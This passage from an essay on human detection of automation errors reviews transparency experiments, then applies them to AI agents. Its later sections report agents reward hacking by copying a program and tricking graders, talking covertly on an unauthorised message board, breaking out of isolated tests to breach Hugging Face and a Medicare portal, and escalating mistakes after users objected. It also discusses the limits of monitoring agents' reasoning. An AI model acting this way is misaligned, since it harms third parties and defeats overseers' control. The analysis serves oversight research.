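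The first two experiments are the best evidence that transparency can speed up detection, because they used professionals and realistic work. The third shows that it can also make detection worse. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir suggest that the operators could not follow both the plant and the automated system, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. An operator can know which step an automated procedure has reached and still miss a pressure drifting out of range.

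Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that what works for individual components will work for automation that acts like an agent. That caution is sensible, but the third experiment changed the automation, the operators' task and the position of the information all at once, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Perhaps the displays would have helped if they had shown the system's next step beside the valve it was about to open.

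The content of the messages may matter too. In the second experiment, operators rated their awareness of the situation higher when messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In the first experiment, the feedback covered only what had failed, and the more transparent display made no difference to operators' ratings of their awareness. These ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

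### Better understanding can take longer

A ship's navigator usually has more time than a driver, so explanations are promising on ships. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

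More transparency gave the navigators a better awareness of the situation without adding to their mental workload. It also cancelled out the effect of complex traffic, which normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do when the display showed its reasoning.

This delay is not the same as a delay in detecting an error, because a navigator who reads for ten seconds longer might discover a mistake that a quick glance would have missed. A navigator whose ship will meet another in 15 minutes has time for this, but the drivers in the Volvo experiments had only three seconds in total. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with transparency where time is critical.

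People can also use advice less well when they have less time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Transparency made them more accurate but did not make up for the harm from the shorter deadline.

How information is presented probably affects how long people take to use it. Gegoff and colleagues used symbols and bar charts in their experiment on unmanned vehicles. Participants made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average with the more detailed display, compared with 18.0 seconds with the simpler one. The researchers suggest that graphics explain why their display saved time when some earlier, mostly text-based ones had not. The more detailed display also showed the calculation as well as the result, so participants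 had less to work out themselves.

### Explaining in advance what a ship's aid considers

An explanation given before the task takes no reading time during it. Pharmer and colleagues tested such an explanation with Caskade, an aid that recommends which way a ship should turn to avoid a collision. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students each steered through 40 short encounters online, 32 of which required a turn. They had 8 seconds after each recommendation to choose a manoeuvre. Caskade was wrong in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

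The collision rules that the students had learned generally favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. In an earlier study by Wickens and others, Caskade's calculation did not include these rules, and students often rejected its advice to turn left. For the new experiment, the researchers added the rules to the calculation and told the students so. A recommendation to turn left now meant that other factors had outweighed the rules.

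| | Earlier study | With the rules included and explained |
|---|---|---|
| Turn recommendations followed | 66% | 72% |
| Correct recommendations to turn left followed | 48% | 61% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 85% | 68% |

Students followed more advice overall and less of the wrong advice, but the new explanation may not be the reason. The results come from separate groups of students in separate studies, and the researchers had changed the aid as well as the explanation. The students may have followed the new Caskade more often because its advice was more sensible. The last row is also based on only four wrong recommendations per student.

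The earlier figures are uncertain too. Pharmer and colleagues report them as 66% and 48% in their results, but write in their introduction that students in the earlier study followed 71% of all advice and 63% of the advice to turn left. The higher figures may cover a different set of trials. If they are the right comparison, the explanation made almost no difference to either rate.

The evidence on safety is no stronger. When discussing the first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues conclude that students steered more safely than in the earlier study, as measured by the distance between the ships. But in their general discussion, they say that this distance was equivalent and that the predicted improvement did not appear. The experiment therefore gives some reason to explain an aid's criteria in advance, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the benefit. A proper test would give everyone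 the same version of Caskade and explain its criteria to only half of them.

### Why confidence estimates did not help

The second experiment did have a proper comparison group. All 56 students received the same recommendations, and half also saw Caskade's confidence in each one. This time Caskade was wrong in 8 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn, more often when the choice was difficult.

The confidence estimates had no significant effect on how often students followed the advice, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered. Students followed 61% of the wrong recommendations with the estimates and 51% without them. Based on the published standard errors, the estimates could have lowered this share by as much as about 8 percentage points or raised it by as much as 26, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a considerable harm.

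One reason may be that the estimates were a poor guide to Caskade's reliability:

| Difficulty of the choice | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were correct | Recommendations followed by all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

Caskade was always right about the easy choices and little better than chance on the hard ones, yet its stated confidence varied by only 15 points. A student who took the numbers at face value would have had little reason to treat the two cases differently. Students in both groups saw a score after each encounter, and they followed Caskade's advice less often when the choice was hard. Apparently, they could get much of the information that the confidence estimates were meant to provide from these scores or from the positions of the ships.

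Simpler confidence labels did no better overall. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students judged advice about unmanned vehicles from an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half of them, the aid also displayed its confidence as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, these students took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice. The two effects cancelled out, so the label made students more suspicious without helping them tell wrong advice from correct advice.

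The same paper describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice on dealing with ice. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice uncritically than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

### Higher accuracy without more errors caught

In most of these experiments, accuracy is a combined score for accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it can rise even when people catch no more errors. Suppose an aid gives 90 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. With a simple display, people accept 79 of the correct ones and reject 7 of the wrong ones, so 86% of their decisions are right. If a better display leads them to accept 85 of the correct ones but they still reject only 7 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 92%, while the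 number of wrong recommendations they accept stays at 3.

Gegoff and colleagues found something similar. When a plan was correct, participants accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 88% of the time with the simpler display and 94% with the detailed one. But the detailed display had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong plans. When the aid was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of wrong plans with the detailed display and 67% with the simpler one. The shorter decision times covered only correct decisions, so they do not show that people recognised errors sooner.

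Other experiments with unmanned vehicles found the same tendency to agree. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency helped people distinguish correct from wrong advice, but mainly because they accepted more of the correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with the more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

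People may agree with automation more because a detailed display makes it look as if somebody has already checked the output. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency led participants to verify the automation less and decide faster, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The paper presents this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the checks were unnecessary. But when failures are rare, an operator who checks less can take longer to notice one.

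In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, greater transparency made participants more accurate, but messages telling them to check more carefully did not. Some participants received these messages, which asked them to take their time and examine the display, whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate.

### Explanations that reassure and explanations that unsettle

Explanations can also change how an operator interprets behaviour that has already surprised them. Springer and Whittaker studied this in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), using a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. In their main experiment, 41 people recruited online each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience while a meter showed the program's estimate. For some participants, the program also coloured individual words to show how it had interpreted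 each one.

This explanation was faithful, because the program did add up scores for single words. It was also easy to check, because the writers knew what they had felt. The difference between their own rating of the text and the program's estimate as they remembered it measured how far the program had violated their expectations.

Without the coloured words, people judged the program almost entirely by this difference. The larger it was, the less accurate they thought the program was (correlation −0.90). With the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The coloured words lowered people's opinion of the program when its estimate matched their expectations and raised it when the estimate did not.

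People whose expectations had been met were unsettled by mistakes they would not otherwise have seen. One had written "I was not thrilled" and found that the program treated "thrilled" as very positive. This partly helps error detection, because the program had a real flaw that was not visible from the correct overall result. But an operator who loses confidence over such details might start to override a system that is performing well.

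In Springer and Whittaker's study, writers who had good reason to think the program's estimate was wrong became more forgiving when they saw how the program had reached it. This is worrying because a message such as "Slowing for obstacle" might likewise reassure a driver whose car is braking on an empty road. However, the study measured opinions, not how soon anyone stepped in, and participants had nothing to lose if the program was wrong. The result is a reason to test explanations on systems that are failing.

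In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) found that when an autonomous car gave passengers wrong information, the effect on their trust depended on the driving situation. A passenger may overlook a wrong explanation on a quiet road but take it much more seriously in a dangerous place. If the car is driving correctly, a wrong explanation can also create the mismatched expectations that transparency is meant to remove, and lead someone to intervene unnecessarily.

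People may not notice when an explanation has made them worse at their task. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and others in which participants who received more information about a machine learning system performed worse but said they understood its reasoning better. Asking operators whether a display helps them understand the system is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them catch its errors. Designers can learn more by timing how long operators take to respond to unexpected failures in a simulator, with and without the display.

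## Do the findings apply to AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. A user might ask one to write a program or research public spending, then leave it to work. As with an autopilot, a user who has wrong expectations of the agent could take longer to notice its errors. But most of the evidence so far comes from machines with a narrow job, and much of it from machines that follow written rules, whereas agents have neither a narrow job nor written rules.

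### How agents differ from autopilots

Rushby could describe an autopilot as a handful of modes and events. Nobody can describe an agent this way, because its behaviour comes from training and its developers learn what it does largely by testing it. Training can also teach an agent things its developers did not intend. In its technical report on a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased during the training runs. A class on the agent's limits could not have covered this behaviour before anyone knew about it.

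Adaptive cruise control can only change a car's speed, but an agent can do anything its tools allow. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 60 of them, nobody could intervene in time, for example because the agent acted faster than a person could react or took a consequential step without asking for approval. In another 42, an intervention or handover failed. In 25 of these, the agent continued or escalated its mistake after the user objected. Typing an objection doesn't give the user control the way braking does, because the agent only receives more text to process. These counts don't measure how common the problems are, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

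Users also often inspect an agent's work only after it has finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, one of whom reported watching YouTube while a coding agent worked. If an agent makes a mistake in the first minute of an hour-long run, a sign of it may be in the log for 59 minutes before the user looks. The user must then find the step that went wrong, a task that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies.

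An agent's mistake can spread before anyone detects it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications for its users. The agent wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Developers update agents often, and an update can introduce errors in tasks that users have stopped checking. Agents also write fluently, so users may judge them as they would judge a person. Someone who can explain calculus can almost certainly add, but a language model that can explain calculus may still make mistakes in addition.

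### Judging a model from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences. Respondents to an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

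For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected of the other. The researchers therefore focused on pairs where a change was likely. These changes followed patterns that a program could partly predict from the wording of the questions.

Vafa and colleagues also showed how a better model can lead to worse results. In their example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions. Another can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 50 arithmetic questions and 25 of each kind of calculus:

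| | Arithmetic-only model | Model with some calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user trusts it with | 50 on arithmetic | All 100 |
| Correct answers | 50 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 25 |

If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the user is worse off with the more capable model. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when the stakes were low, but the largest could do worse when the stakes were high, because a brief interaction made people expect too much of them.

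This result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 was among the most capable models the researchers tested. They also did not observe people delegating real work. They used their model of how beliefs change to predict which questions people would hand over.

People also overestimate how reliable individual answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the models' explanations. If only 60% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct, the error is 20 percentage points. Across several models, and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, the average error was much smaller for the models' confidence than for people's. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mainly too confident. The explanations evidently did not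 convey how reliable each answer was.

Showing users the model's confidence could help, but only if that confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest. Users would therefore get the least reliable warnings on hard tasks, where they most need them. The students using the ship-steering aid had a similar problem, because it reported similar confidence for easy and hard choices.

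Both studies of confidence concern single answers, but an agent's work involves many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A user who has seen one step go well can easily expect too much of the whole run.

### Missed defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on people supervising an agent. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it contained an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, and the checks passed. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

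Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have revealed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

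| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. A reminder to check the code would have addressed only the six tasks in which participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. Far more often, they checked the wrong thing. In five tasks they produced evidence of the defect but did not understand it, like the Berlin students who opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

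Programming skill helped more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. This suggests that users need to understand the work they delegate, and that they don't gain this understanding by using agents frequently. But participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

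After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. This fits the evidence from Berlin that people learn from experiencing a failure. However, everyone received the feedback, so participants may have improved with practice instead. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

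Any extra caution after a failure may not have lasted. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, which is too little evidence to do much more than justify a larger experiment. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after an obvious one.

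The experiment did not measure how long participants took to detect a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, but the longer time includes the repair. The researchers also found no reliable outward sign of who would catch a defect, including in eye movements and heart rate. Participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

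These results may also overstate how well people supervise agents in ordinary work. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent has worked correctly for months. On the other hand, people may check important work more carefully than a short exercise.

### Early signs before the Hugging Face attack

Developers supervise agents too, and their mistakes can affect people who never chose to use one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in an environment that was meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Its technical report describes several earlier signs of trouble:

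| Date | What OpenAI staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
| 27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Somebody or something had taken control of an internal service | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
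| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal systems, later traced to the tests | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours |

The detection time depends on which sign starts the clock. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first observation in May. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

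OpenAI's account partly supports the view that a wrong expectation was to blame. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or see the significance of the agents' communication. It does not say what the on-call staff expected when they let the test continue in June. They may have thought a serious breach unlikely. They may also have found the activity hard to interpret, because a test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity even when everything is working. In that case, the activity would have been weak evidence of a breach, as in the last row of the earlier table of odds.

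Communication within OpenAI failed too. Responders had connected the activity to a message board on 27 June, but the leaders still did not know about it more than a week later. The company now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must be involved and who can stop a test.

A pattern in the agents' behaviour could also have helped staff decide where to look. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. If staff had known this, they could have treated a long run on an unsolved task as more likely to go wrong. OpenAI found the pattern only when it investigated afterwards.

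OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. An earlier response might have prevented the attack, but staff had already made repairs on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another way out.

Outside investigators have not explained the delay. Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Redwood Research, which took part, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The evidence on why staff responded late therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

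### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to review its earlier runs, and it found another intrusion. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

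Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to Australia's parliament in November. The dates are Australian, and the access took place on 18 June in UTC:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
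| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's statement, OpenAI delayed the report because it wanted to finish investigating before it gave a detailed account, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

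None of these accounts explains the first delay. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, which were signs of a problem, but no account shows that anyone at OpenAI saw these refusals at the time. The retrospective review covered billions of runs, far more than people could watch. A wrong expectation may have influenced how OpenAI monitored such runs, but the evidence does not establish this.

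Services Australia, which owns the portal, also missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had not detected it. Services Australia could not have had a mental model of the agent, because it did not know the agent was there. Training operators or giving them better displays would not have helped, though better monitoring of the portal might have.

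### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text could give an operator all three levels of transparency: what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. But the agent generates the text, so the explanation may be plausible without reflecting how the agent reached its decision.

OpenAI's investigation is somewhat encouraging. Some agents had tried to trick the automated graders into thinking that they had not cheated, but they described these attempts openly in their written reasoning, where a person or program could have caught them. However, a search that relies on written reasoning will miss any scheme the agent does not write down. OpenAI partly addressed this by also reviewing the agents' actions and final outputs.

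Written reasoning cannot help if nobody reads it in time. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of its staff's coding agents, not of agents in research tests such as these. The company has since extended automated monitoring to more of its research, and says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail, and does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

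At this scale, even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms in a billion runs. OpenAI wants staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If each false alarm took half an hour to rule out, 1,000 of them would take 500 hours.

In a separate post, OpenAI says it is devoting much more computing power to monitoring reasoning, and links its stronger safeguards partly to the abilities of its Astra model. Written reasoning then serves mainly as input to an automatic monitor rather than as a display for an operator. The monitor also needs other evidence, because the reasoning may be misleading. The alert that exposed the agents on 19 July came from a tool that detected unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, and it did not depend on what the agents had written.

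Like other explanations, the agent's written reasoning could take ordinary users time to read and reassure them when the agent is wrong. In the coding experiment, some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can expose an error, but only if the user can tell what the tests leave out.

### Claims that researchers have yet to test on agents

The coding experiment does not show how much sooner people would have noticed an agent's errors if they had had a better mental model of it. To measure this, a study would have to vary what users know about the agent while keeping their programming skill the same.

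The study also does not show whether practice with an agent's failures works better than a warning, as it did with the life support simulator in Berlin, because every participant received both the warning about the checks and the feedback. A trial could give the warning to one group and the feedback to another, then let the agent work correctly for several weeks before its first silent error.

Experiments on transparency leave a similar gap. An agent resembles the automated system that ran whole procedures in the nuclear control room, where extra displays brought no clear benefit. Users might therefore follow an agent's reasoning and overlook the result. Researchers could test this by showing some users the reasoning, some the agent's actions and others only the finished work.

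Older experiments also suggest that people stay more aware when they still choose the actions themselves. With agents, this may depend on how often they ask for approval. After approving 200 harmless steps, a user may approve the next one without reading it, but if they see only the result, they may find an error too late. The incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* include consequential actions taken without approval, but they cannot show how many errors an approval step would have caught.

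Detection time should be easier to measure for an agent than for a car. An agent's log can record when each sign of an error first appeared, and the interface can record when the user opened the log. Researchers could then separate the time before the user looks from the time the user needs to recognise the error.
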